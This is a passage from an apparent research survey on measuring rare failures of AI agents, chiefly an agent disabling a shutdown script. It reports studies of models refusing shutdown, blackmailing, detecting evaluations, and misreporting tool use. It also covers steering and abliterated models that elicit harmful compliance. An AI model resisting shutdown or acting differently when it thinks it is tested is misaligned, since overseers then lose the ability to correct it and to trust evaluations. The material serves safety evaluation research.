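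On both benchmarks, each model continued prefixes from its own recorded runs. These are close to natural histories, except that Biyani and colleagues added the shutdown instructions to the prompt at replay, so the agent had written the recorded steps under a slightly different prompt. In the developer sessions, all seven models continued the same recordings, often written by another model. The benchmark figures are therefore better evidence of how a model responds to a request in the middle of its own work. Converting them into a rate per run still requires an estimate of how likely operators are to send a request, and when they would send it. DeepSeek's 3.6% on SWE-bench averages over evenly spread positions, but if operators mostly interrupt near the end, the 6.1% from the last tenth is more relevant.

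These experiments also show how much the number of prefixes can matter. Each model gave about 3,000 responses per benchmark, all continuing from just 50 recorded runs. Biyani and colleagues resampled whole tasks and got a 95% interval of 1.5% to 6.2% for DeepSeek on SWE-bench. Treating the 3,000 responses as independent would have given about 2.9% to 4.3%, so the estimate was about as precise as one from 240 independent responses. For Qwen on the same benchmark, the two methods give nearly the same interval. Fable 5 never failed to comply on Terminal-Bench with the check in place. But if a dangerous kind of history arises in 1 run in 50, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 recordings contains it.

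### Histories that the model did not write

Evaluators often give a model a history that someone else produced, because reaching rare situations this way takes little compute. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) starts several base models, which have not yet learned to act as agents, from the same opening steps of another model's run. This makes the comparison between them fair, but the result doesn't measure how often any of them would show the same behavior in its own runs, since perhaps none would have begun that way.

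The gap can be very large. In the stock-trading test of Menon and colleagues, several newer models that barely drifted in their own runs drifted after taking over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already done so. The newer models often fail from that prefix, but their chance of reaching it themselves is close to zero, so it may add a negligible amount to their overall failure rate. All the takeovers in this test started from one recorded simulation, so repeating them gives no evidence about other histories. In a related test, the models inherited a run in which GPT-4o-mini had pursued low emissions and should by then have gone back to pursuing profit. GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently returned to the right goal within 10 steps after a 16-step emissions phase, but only GPT-5.1 did so after a 32-step phase.

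Edited histories are more useful for finding causes. Arike and colleagues tested whether drift came from the length of the context or from patterns in it. Drift was lower when they replaced the earlier phase of a run with one message that repeated a single token, and higher when they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random sentences. This suggests that length alone does not explain drift. No agent would write either history, so the experiment cannot give a rate for real runs.

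Unnatural text can also have too little effect. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt, into the models' reasoning. The blackmail rate changed very little, whether the sentences were handwritten, came from other models, or had been written by the same model in a different context. But when the researchers resampled the model at that point until it wrote a sentence with the intended meaning, the effect was much larger, and for some targets blackmail disappeared.

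The developer in the example could use this method by resampling step 400 until the agent writes a line about the shutdown script, instead of typing one into its reasoning. The text would then be natural, and the share of attempts that succeed would estimate the probability used in the formula. The method saves a limited amount of computation, because a line that the agent writes once in 10,000 attempts takes about 10,000 attempts to get. These experiments involved single sentences in short reasoning traces, and nobody has tested whether the difference is as large 40,000 tokens into an agent's run.

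### Prefixes produced under steering

Steering can reach a rare prefix faster. The developer might record ordinary runs up to step 396, steer the agent towards the warning sign for four steps, then switch the steering off and let the target model continue. The developer then multiplies the share of continuations that fail by the prefix's importance weight. This weight covers only the steered steps, because the target model generates the continuations without steering.

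However, the target model has to start from the text alone. Software normally stores a model's internal activations for the text so far to avoid recomputing them, and after steering, the stored activations still contain the effect of the added vector. Unless the developer recomputes them without the vector, the continuation comes from a partly steered model, and the weight is wrong.

Some evidence suggests that an altered beginning keeps its influence after the alteration stops. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose reasoning traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted longer and longer portions of each trace under the same question without the hint, sampling 100 answers each time. The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the trace, and the increase was usually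 gradual. In an agent, steering might likewise raise the chance of failure through many small choices rather than one visible sign. The weights would still account for this, but a developer reading the prefix might see nothing unusual.

Strong steering can also change behaviour in ways unrelated to the steering vector's direction. *VERS* reports that even control edits suppressed doubt at higher strengths, so the experiment used a weak vector and added it only once. Steered prefixes have the same coverage problem as fully steered runs.

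### When the history looks like a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that its history is artificial. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models harmless questions, such as whether they preferred indie or blockbuster games, and inserted text arguing for the option the model did not normally choose. When asked whether the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. When the inserted text was reasoning, it returned to its usual choice 48.6% of the time, often without identifying the insertion. A model can therefore reject a written history without showing that it has detected it.

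For corrigibility, this would tend to make the estimate too low. A normally compliant agent might disable the shutdown script if it had decided to do so itself, but return to its usual behaviour if an evaluator had written that decision into its history. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the histories in a test of whether models continue seriously misaligned actions. They had no genuine histories of this kind to compare, so some of those answers may be a reaction to the misaligned content. When they only asked models to continue ordinary conversations containing replaced replies, the models almost never remarked on the replacement.

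A model may not recognise even its own history after a reload. One of the team's pipelines inserted hidden formatting tags into earlier messages, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a clue that the history was not its own. Opus 4.6 said that it had not produced most of its own successful runs on SWE-bench. A developer can check for this problem by continuing randomly chosen, unedited prefixes once each and comparing the endings with those of the original runs. The two sets should differ only by chance, at least in behaviours common enough to measure.

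The inserted event may also reveal that the run is a test. In ShutdownMod, Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The developer sessions averaged 0.43 before the shutdown exchange and 0.79 after it, while the benchmarks scored above 0.9 at both points. However, real deployment transcripts from a separate collection averaged 0.81, so the judge models tended to suspect a test anyway. Their scores for the developer sessions fell from 0.85 when the shutdown request came early to 0.74 when it came late. If the tested agents also became less suspicious, some late non-compliance might occur because the test looked more real, but the pooled non-compliance rate in those sessions hardly changed with the request's position. The tested agents may not reach the same conclusions as the judge models.

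*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) replayed real ChatGPT conversations, without inserting anything, and had a model write the next reply. A detector based on GPT-5.2 labelled about 5% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional evaluations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. This suggests that natural prefixes largely solve the problem of recognisable tests for ordinary chat. However, a test of shutdown still needs a shutdown request or a script, and most real conversations contain neither.

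### Restoring the environment

Continuing a run requires restoring the files, processes and accounts as they were when the run was cut, as well as the text. ShutdownMod mostly avoids this requirement by scoring the agent's immediate response and blocking task commands. It therefore can't detect an agent that agrees to stop and then interferes with the shutdown. Biyani and colleagues point out that a recorded decision to stop does not establish that the process would have stayed off.

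*MiRL* (2026), a method for training agents out of specific misbehaviours, rebuilds the environment by rerunning the recorded commands in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the original system. It discards a prefix if any command's output differs from the recording. This ensures a close match, but it can bias a failure rate, because prefixes with commands that depend on the network, the time or other processes are more likely to be discarded. Long prefixes are also discarded more often. If 1 command in 100 returned a different output, only about 2% of prefixes with 400 commands would remain.

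To isolate the effect of a poor environment, Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own replayed conversations with its replies in actual use. To isolate the effect of borrowed prefixes, they compared its replies to its own conversations with its replies to GPT-5.2's conversations. The largest errors came mainly from the environment. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. With a perfect environment, their largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The two models were closely related and each trial was a single reply, so borrowed prefixes may cause larger errors in a long agent run.

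For agents, the team had another model simulate the results of tool calls, using about 120,000 recorded coding runs by OpenAI employees. When the simulator had the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the simulator had none of these, the judge made that mistake 11.6% of the time. But the original run helps less when the agent acts differently than it did in the recording, and disabling a shutdown script usually means doing so. The simulator would then have to make up what happens next, including whether the agent's edit worked and whether anyone noticed.

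Saving the whole environment at the cut avoids this problem for everything inside a sandbox. MiRL's recordings lack such snapshots because saving one at every step would take too much storage, but the developer in the example needs only one per run, at step 400. Each continuation can then start from its own copy, with a working shutdown script that the agent can actually disable.

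## Branching runs as they approach a failure

In multilevel splitting, a developer saves a run whenever it moves one stage closer to the failure, and starts several copies from that point. Restarting every run from step 400 would use as many tokens on agents that have never seen the shutdown script as on agents that are planning to disable it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying the risks of AI agents, traces splitting to Kahn and Harris in 1951. Researchers have since applied splitting and related methods to language models, but only on short texts.

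### Three stages to a disabled script

Suppose the agent opens the shutdown script in 10% of runs. In 4% of those runs it goes on to write a plan for keeping the script from working, and in 5% of the runs with a plan it disables the script. If every failure passes through these stages, then

failure rate = 0.10 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.0002

which is 1 in 5,000, although none of the three probabilities is very small.

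*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (López and Azarbahram, 2026) describes the procedure for simulated wireless networks. For the agent, the developer would start 1,000 runs and pause each one as soon as the agent opened the script, which would happen in about 100. The developer would then make ten copies of each paused run and continue these 1,000 copies until the agent wrote a plan or the task ended. About 40 would produce a plan. The developer would make 25 copies of each of these, and the agent would disable the script in about 50 of the resulting 1,000 copies. Multiplying 100/1,000, 40/1,000 and 50/1,000 gives an estimate of about 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000 runs.

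If all 3,000 attempts were independent, the error would be

(relative standard error)² ≈ (1/1,000) × [0.90/0.10 + 0.96/0.04 + 0.95/0.05] = 0.052

or about 23% of the rate. A direct count needs about 96,000 runs to do as well. If the agent tends to open the script around step 400, splitting takes about 70 million tokens and the direct count takes 4.8 billion.

*A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026) summarises a 1999 analysis by Glasserman and colleagues, which suggests making enough copies to keep the number of runs roughly steady from stage to stage. Making far more multiplies the computation at every stage, while the runs die out if there are far fewer. López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, warns that runs can also die out when a stage is too hard to reach. Using more stages that are each easier to reach helps. Five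 stages of about 18% each would give the same precision as the three above with about 28% fewer attempts, but an agent's path to the failure may not divide into stages like these.

### Pausing, copying and resuming an agent

Splitting works only if the developer can stop a run at any point, resume it from there, and get a different continuation each time. According to López and Azarbahram, the vast majority of network simulators allow this, but an agent's environment often does not.

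The developer cannot know when the agent will open the script, so the harness has to check after every step whether it has, and save the files, processes and conversation as soon as it does. Anything outside the sandbox is again a problem, because ten copies that share one email account or code repository will see one another's changes.

Each copy also needs its own random seed. If the saved state includes the state of the random-number generator used to sample tokens, all ten copies will write the same text. Chance events in the environment also need to be drawn separately for each copy, because the developer learns less if all ten encounter the same simulated network fault.

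The remaining requirement is a score that tracks progress towards the failure. López and Azarbahram say the score should rise on average as the failure approaches, and should rise early enough to give warning. A network has natural candidates for this score, such as the backlog of unfinished work. An agent usually has none, as Yang and colleagues point out for an agent that deletes important data. A developer could train a model to predict the failure from ordinary runs, but only 1 in 5,000 of those runs would contain the failure.

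Some researchers have looked for alternatives to writing the stages by hand. *SCARCE* (2026) learns a measure of progress from data, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies splitting to a model's activations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines stages by how severe a response is and chooses each threshold from the samples collected so far. For an agent, writing the stages by hand is probably still the simplest approach, but it requires guessing how the failure comes about.

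### When the failure skips the stages

Suppose only half of the failures, or 1 in 10,000 runs, pass through the guessed stages, and the other half happen without warning. For example, the agent might clear out a folder of old files without checking them and delete the shutdown script too.

If the developer counts a failure only when the agent has opened the script and written a plan, the estimate settles at half the true rate, however many runs they add. They can remove this bias by treating an abrupt failure as having passed every stage at once. But a batch of 1,000 initial runs has only a 10% chance of containing an abrupt failure, and without one the estimate is still about half the true rate. When an abrupt failure does occur, it adds 1 in 1,000 to the estimate, which is then more than five times too high. Measuring abrupt failures therefore takes as many runs with splitting as with direct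 counting.

We don't yet know how many corrigibility failures are abrupt. The shortcuts that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues recorded are mildly encouraging because in most cases the agent had tried the official route first, so a blocked route could serve as an early stage. But an agent can disable a script with one command, and it may not write down a plan first.

### Many failures from few histories

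The 23% error above assumes that the 3,000 attempts are independent. López and Azarbahram say that their formula ignores dependence between stages. The final 1,000 copies all come from about 40 histories in which the agent wrote a plan, so they have the same weakness as repeated continuations of 40 recorded prefixes. If a tenth of these histories lead to a disabled script half the time and the rest never do, the true relative error is about 53%.

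Repeating the whole procedure from the beginning shows the problem. The developer could split the same number of attempts into ten repetitions with 100 attempts per stage. If the histories were as uneven as this, about two thirds of the repetitions would give an estimate of zero, and most of the others would give one well above the true rate. The average of the ten estimates is still unbiased, and their spread gives a realistic but rough idea of its error.

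*Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning* similarly copies promising partial solutions in mathematical reasoning. Wrong answers were much more likely when a few partial solutions held most of the weight. A developer using splitting could likewise record how many of the original runs still have descendants at each stage.

### Weighted Ensemble sampling

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind. The method requires only a way to group similar partial outputs, not a set of stages.

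Each of N runs starts with a weight of 1/N. At every checkpoint, the program sorts the runs into groups and adds up the weight in each group. It then draws about the same number of copies from each group, choosing runs in proportion to their weights, and divides the group's weight equally among its copies. The target model writes every token. At the end, the estimate is the total weight of the runs that contain the failure.

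If 20 of 1,000 agent runs show a warning sign at the checkpoint, the program turns these 20 into 500 copies with a weight of 0.02/500 = 0.00004 each. It thins the other 980 to 500 runs with a weight of 0.00196 each. If 1% of the copies with the sign go on to fail, the weights of those five failures add up to 0.0002. A single failure in a run without the sign adds almost 0.002, about ten times the true rate.

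Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups, but the grouping affects how noisy it is. A good grouping puts runs with a similar chance of eventual failure together. Early on, the judge's score predicts that chance poorly, because the first few words of a text that will turn out toxic may look harmless. Their method, which needs no training, therefore groups early prefixes by the model's internal activations, using a standard clustering algorithm, and switches to the judge's score at a later checkpoint.

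The first test used TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The rare event was a story that a classifier scored as toxic. For one opening, about a girl and a cabinet, the estimated rate from more than a million direct samples was 1.24 in 100,000. Each method then used 14,336 samples per estimate, and Liu and colleagues report results over 40 repetitions. The table includes twisted sequential Monte Carlo, a related method that relies on learned predictions of failure.

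| Method | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation of the estimates | Estimates of zero | Efficiency relative to direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% | 1 |
| Weighted Ensemble, activations from layer 4, then score | 1.29 | 2.0 | 3% | 2.2 |
| Weighted Ensemble, activations from layer 3, then score | 1.19 | 2.9 | 9% | 1.0 |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | 1.86 | 4.8 | 6% | 0.4 |
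| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.0 | 91% | 0.2 |
| Angell and colleagues' steering | 1.67 | 3.7 | 11% | 0.6 (calculated) |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.3 | 13% | 0.5 (calculated) |

The best version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, but a version that used different activations was no more efficient. Grouping by the judge's score alone was worse than not grouping. Steering and twisted sequential Monte Carlo were both less efficient than direct sampling, based on efficiency figures derived from the spreads that Liu and colleagues published.

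Even the best version had a typical error of 1.6 times the rate itself. Its estimates were almost always above zero, whereas direct sampling would return zero about five times in six, but a single estimate could still be badly wrong. The averages also can't show which method is most accurate, because the million direct samples contained only about 13 toxic stories, which makes the reference rate uncertain by about 28%.

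The second test used harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 1,024 answers per estimate and five repetitions. For three of the requests to Llama, the reference rates were 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, and Weighted Ensemble gave 2.2%, 3.2% and 0.31%. It came closer to the reference rate than steering or twisted sequential Monte Carlo on all three. But at the two higher rates, its estimates varied about as much as estimates from direct sampling would have, or more. It had a clear advantage over direct sampling only at 0.25%, and five repetitions are too few to measure that advantage well.

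If a developer broadens the definition of failure after Weighted Ensemble runs are complete, those runs still give an unbiased estimate. This would be useful for corrigibility, where people may disagree about borderline cases. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the toxicity threshold for another story opening, which raised the reference rate from 4 to 29 in 100,000. The reused Weighted Ensemble samples gave estimates within 15% of the new rate, and within about 2% when the groups came from activations. Samples from the two methods that had aimed at the original event gave estimates about 60% too low.

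The version that Liu and colleagues found most reliable averages the final layer's activations over all the tokens so far. In a long agent run, a few lines about the shutdown script would hardly change that average after 40,000 tokens of ordinary programming, so a developer would probably do better to use only the activations from the latest step.

### Learned predictions of failure

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a function to look at a partial text and predict how promising it is. For estimating a failure rate, this function, the twist, should predict the chance that the run will eventually fail. The program advances many runs in parallel, and after each block of tokens it gives every run the factor

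[p(new tokens) / q(new tokens)] × [twist now / twist before]

The first ratio is the block's importance weight, which equals 1 if the target model wrote the block. The program then copies runs in proportion to their factors. A run whose predicted chance of failure has risen from 0.001 to 0.01 gets about ten times as many copies as one whose prediction has not changed. The estimate is the product of the average factors for all blocks.

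*Foresight* (2026), which applies the method to molecular simulation, explains why a bad twist does not bias the estimate. The twist starts at 1 and ends as the exact yes-or-no score, and the values in between cancel along any run. The twist must not be zero for a prefix that could still lead to failure, or the program would discard that prefix. A perfect twist would also remove the noise, but it is as hard to compute as the ideal proposal described earlier.

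In practice, the twist has to be learned from examples. Yang and colleagues object that Zhao's training method needs samples that contain the event. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) addresses the difficulty of learning twists when the wanted outputs are unlikely under the original model. Both problems showed up in tests. The version that Yang and colleagues tried did not consistently beat direct sampling, and in Liu and colleagues' test with a reference rate of 0.25%, twisted sequential Monte Carlo found no harmful answers in five repetitions.

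With intermediate levels, a twist could avoid this problem by first learning to predict a milder, more common event and then a more severe one. Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, published by Liu and three of the same co-authors in August 2026, combines levels with twists. For the agent, the milder event might be opening the shutdown script. The twist would then depend on the same guess about stages as ordinary splitting, but a wrong guess would make the estimate noisier rather than biased.

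### Rewriting the ends of finished texts

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, start from a complete text instead of a partial one. Their program cuts the text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and decides whether to keep the new version. In the simplest case it keeps the new version with probability

min(1, exp[b × (new score − old score)])

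where b sets how strongly it favours high scores. With b = 1, an ending that lowers the score by 2 survives 14% of the time. Repeating this many times produces a chain of texts, each an edited version of the one before. In the long run, the chain visits each text in proportion to its probability under the model times exp(b × score). Dorman and colleagues ran chains at several values of b, added some ordinary samples, and used a method from computational chemistry to combine them into one estimate of the original distribution.

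They tested this on TinyStories-8M, using 100-token endings to one story opening. One of the two scores was a readability index, where a high value meant the text was too hard for children. With about 400 million tokens, the chains gave estimates for texts orders of magnitude rarer than any that direct sampling found with the same number. Some of the most extreme texts were long repetitions of "ru", which were quite likely under the model once they had begun.

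Successive texts in a chain are similar, so eight million of them contain much less information than eight million independent samples. Dorman and colleagues discarded the first tenth of each chain and any set of chains that failed a standard convergence test. They computed their intervals by resampling whole chains. Doubling the chains' length still changed some of the estimates for the rarest events by nearly their full value. They think those estimates are probably right to within an order of magnitude. Yang and colleagues point out that nobody has checked the estimates against an independent reference.

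Yang and colleagues also ran the method on events whose rates they knew. It gave estimates for moderately frequent events but never found an event rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They attribute this to the small edits. A chain that has found one way to produce the event may have to pass through many low-scoring texts before it finds another. For an agent, rewriting the shutdown script and changing its permissions could be separated in this way. Yang and colleagues developed a competing method, but Dorman and colleagues report a similar limitation. They say the method needs a smoothly varying substitute for the property of interest when that property is almost always zero.

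An outside researcher could in principle use the chains on a model whose weights are private, because they need only the model's completions. For a long agent run, however, they would take an extremely large amount of computation. A random cut leaves on average half the run to regenerate, or 25,000 tokens in the example, and the developer would have to restore the environment to its state at the cut. Eight million edits, as in Dorman and colleagues' experiment, would take 200 billion tokens, while direct counting needs 25 billion to measure a rate of 1 in 5,000 to within 10%.

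### Splitting and reweighting in long runs

Splitting and Weighted Ensemble have an advantage over steered or retrained models on long runs because the target model writes every token, so there are no importance weights to multiply over 50,000 tokens. In Weighted Ensemble with two equal groups, no run can have more than twice the weight it would have in a direct count, regardless of its length. The error can still be high because copying runs at many checkpoints reduces the number of independent histories, as the poor result with random groups shows. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo is an intermediate case. It needs importance weights if it alters the token probabilities, but it applies them one block at a time and drops the worst runs along the way.

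For the agent that disables its script once in 5,000 runs, splitting needs about 360 million tokens to reach a relative error of 10% if all histories at each stage are equally risky, and about 1.9 billion if only a tenth of the histories with a plan are dangerous. Both splitting figures also assume that every failure passes through the chosen stages. By the earlier estimates, retraining would take about 2 billion tokens and the steering method of Angell and colleagues between 1.25 and 2.5 billion, if the results on short texts carried over to agents. Nobody has published a test of any of these methods on an agent.

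Splitting works less well than steering when the first stage is itself rare. If the agent opened the script in only 1 run in 1,000, the developer would use 50 million tokens on 1,000 complete runs to get about one starting point for splitting. A steered agent could reach the script in most runs. A developer could combine the methods by using steered prefixes to get past a rare stage and splitting from there.

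All of these methods tend to give estimates that are too low when they miss a way of failing, but some may be more likely to miss it than others. Steering or retraining may make one route to the failure rarer, as with route B in the earlier example. In splitting, the 1,000 initial runs are ordinary runs of the target model, so each kind of failure occurs at its natural rate. The developer has about a one in ten chance of seeing a failure among these runs if it happens once in 10,000 runs.

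## Extrapolating from higher temperatures and less safe models

A developer can also estimate a rare failure rate by extrapolation. They change one setting until failures become common, count failures at several values, fit a line and extend it to the target model's own value. This needs no importance weights, but it assumes the trend continues into a range where the developer has seen few or no failures. Researchers have tried varying the sampling temperature and how much of a less safe model is blended with the target model.

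### One choice between two tokens

Suppose the failure depends on a single token and the agent can write only one of two, one of which leads to the failure. Let g be the logit of the failing token minus the logit of the other. If p is the probability of the failing token at temperature T, then

ln[p/(1 − p)] = g/T

The left-hand side is called the log-odds. Plotted against 1/T, it is a straight line.

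| Temperature | Log-odds of failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.52 | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | −5.68 | 0.34% |
| 2 | −4.26 | 1.4% |

A developer who measured the rates at temperatures 1.5 and 2, plotted their log-odds against 1/T, and extended the line to temperature 1 would recover the true rate of 0.02%. Plotting the log-odds against T instead would give about 0.08%, four times the true rate. A line always fits two points perfectly, so the developer needs a third measurement to notice the mistake. At temperature 3, for example, the wrong line predicts a rate of 19%, while the true rate is 5.5%.

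Even if the line is correct, extrapolating saves very few samples here, because it magnifies measurement errors. The log-odds at temperature 1 are three times the value at 1.5 minus twice the value at 2, so if the developer measures both rates to within 10%, the estimate has an error of about 36%. Those measurements take about 36,500 samples, and counting failures directly at temperature 1 with the same number of samples gives almost the same error. Measuring at higher temperatures would save more samples, but the line is less likely to hold there.

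With a real vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, the relationship is no longer a straight line. Suppose 100,000 nonsense tokens each have a logit 20 below that of the best token. Their combined probability is 0.02% at temperature 1, 14% at 1.5 and 82% at 2. This leaves less probability for the failing token, so the failure rate is 0.29% at 1.5 and only 0.25% at 2. A straight line through these two points predicts 0.4% at temperature 1, about 20 times the true rate.

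Truncation removes nonsense tokens, but it can also make the failure rate jump as temperature rises, which a straight line can't describe. In the two-token example, top-p sampling at 0.95 allows only the safe token until its probability drops below 95%, at a temperature of about 2.9. Below that temperature the failure never happens, and above it the rate jumps to 5%.

### Measured effects of temperature

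In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) tested temperature extrapolation directly, on harmful requests to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Biroli made 100 slightly corrupted versions of each of 100 requests and sampled 300 answers of at most 96 tokens to each version at five temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5. Biroli then used the answers at temperature 1 to predict the rates at the other four temperatures.

For small rates, the two-token line amounts to p(T) = p(1)^(1/T). This rule overstated the effect of temperature in both directions. Biroli got better predictions by adding a part that does not depend on temperature:

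p(T) = exp(−c − b/T)

This reduced the error by a factor of 3.7 to 7.5. The constant c matters a lot for a rare failure. If c is 2 and the true rate at temperature 1 is 0.02%, the rate at temperature 2 is 0.52%. A developer who left out c would estimate the rate at temperature 1 by squaring 0.52%, which gives 0.0027%, about seven times too low.

This was an easier problem than the developer's, because a judge model flagged 4.4% of the answers at temperature 1. A human audit of similar answers found that only 14% of the flagged ones were harmful, so the trend may reflect the judge's false positives as much as the model's failures.

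Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, measured how often seven models stop refusing when the temperature is raised. They took the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding, sampled ten answers of up to 128 tokens per prompt at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2, and counted the prompts with at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. For Llama-3.1-8B, these made up 3.2%, 5.9% and 15.6% of the prompts, respectively.

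As a rough test of extrapolation, a line in 1/T through Llama's figures at the two higher temperatures predicts 0.7% at temperature 1, which is too low by a factor of 4.5. The same calculation gives too low a figure for all seven models, though for some by only 10% or 15%. One likely reason is that each share is an average over many prompts. Prompts whose failure rate hardly depends on temperature make up more of the failures at low temperatures, so the average falls more slowly than the line. An average over an agent's tasks could behave the same way.

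*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports an even weaker effect. Gemma-3N-E4B failed on about 7.6% of samples at temperature 1 and 6.8% at 0.7, whereas the two-token line would predict 2.7% at 0.7.

### Hot agents in long runs

In a long run, errors caused by high temperature can end the task before a late failure can happen. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports tests of coding agents built on Qwen3.5-9B on 50 software issues, with up to 500 steps per issue. At temperature 1, the agents resolved 46% to 56% of the issues, depending on the truncation rule. With top-p sampling, they resolved 2% at temperature 1.5 and none at 2.

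Errors also make further errors more likely. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that in long agent tasks, one step off the usual path raised by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next step was also off it.

Suppose that at temperature 2 the agent in the running example has a 1 in 10,000 chance per token of going permanently off course, so that it reaches step 400 in only 1.8% of runs. Even if its chance of disabling the script after that rises from 0.02% at temperature 1 to 1.4%, the failure rate for whole runs is about 0.026%. The developer would see almost the same rate at both temperatures and might conclude that temperature has no effect on the failure.

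Agents can keep working at high temperatures with a different truncation rule, top-nσ sampling. It keeps only tokens whose logits lie within a set number of standard deviations of the highest one, so the set of allowed tokens doesn't grow with temperature. Agents using it resolved 56% of the issues at temperature 1.5 and 60% at 2. But if the deployed agent uses top-p, a developer extrapolating from top-nσ runs would be estimating the failure rate of an agent whose decoding settings differ from the deployed one's.

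Some failures become rarer as the temperature rises. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that models got stuck in endless repetition most often at temperature 0 and least often at temperature 1 when contexts were 128,000 tokens or longer. A corrigibility failure could follow the same pattern if it is rare only because the history leading to it is rare. By the two-token formula, an agent that disables the script 90% of the time after such a history at temperature 1 would do so 75% of the time at temperature 2. The overall rate would depend mainly on whether a higher temperature makes that history more or less common.

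A developer could avoid some of these problems by running the agent normally up to step 400 and raising the temperature only for the continuation. This requires a service that lets users set the temperature and supply a history, but not access to the weights. There seems to be no published test of temperature extrapolation on long agent runs, with or without this change. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of how agents get worse over long tasks, used one moderate temperature and left other temperatures to later work.

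### Blending two models

Logit Path Extrapolation moves the target model towards a less safe model instead of towards randomness. Pernice and Aranguri (2026) introduced it in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. They used Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" copy, a version of the same model with its refusal direction removed. At each token, they computed both models' logits and sampled from a blend:

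blended logits = α × original + (1 − α) × abliterated

The log-odds between two tokens are linear in α, just as they are in 1/T. Unlike with temperature, both endpoints are working language models, so text generated at intermediate values of α is more likely to stay coherent.

The program starts near the original model, at α = 0.95, and moves towards the abliterated one in steps of 0.05. It draws ten answers at each step and stops when at least half comply with the harmful request. It then moves back, drawing between 13 and 100 answers at each step, until it reaches a step with no compliant answers. It fits a line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extends the line to α = 1, the original model, to estimate the rate there. Pernice and Aranguri found that this logarithm was roughly linear in α as long as the rate was not close to 1, but they warn that this may not hold in other settings.

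They tested the method on requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts, keeping only those that the original model never complied with in 100 answers. They split these into two groups by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 answers. The extrapolated rates separated the two groups as well as direct sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer answers.

The measure of separation, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen request from the first group gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen one from the second. It depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 500 from one of 1 in 50,000 usually wouldn't raise it either, because requests with those rates would usually be in the same group. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to finding the riskier requests, and may not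 apply to estimating how often an agent disables its script.

The stopping rule probably makes some estimates too high. If the true rate at one step is 0.3%, a batch of 100 answers has a 26% chance of containing a failure. The program uses the step only if the batch contains one, and the measured rate in those batches averages about 1.2%, four times the true rate. Errors like this at the low end flatten the line and raise the value at α = 1.

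The method also outperformed importance sampling in this test, but the importance sampling used the abliterated model as its proposal. Angell and colleagues tune their proposal to stay close to the target model, so the result is only weak evidence of how the method would compare with theirs.

### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) compared extrapolated rates with direct counts in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. ALE uses two checkpoints, or saved versions, of one model, from before and after safety training. The training made the failure rarer, so reversing its effect should make the failure more common. In their introductory example, they trained Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens using a function that always takes the same time. The failure is using an ordinary equality test instead, because its running time can leak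 information about the secret.

Let d be a token's log probability under the earlier checkpoint minus its log probability under the later one. The amplified model adds k × d to each token's log probability under the earlier checkpoint, then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. Setting k to −1 gives the later checkpoint, and setting it to 0 gives the earlier one. Positive values extrapolate beyond the earlier checkpoint to models less safe than either.

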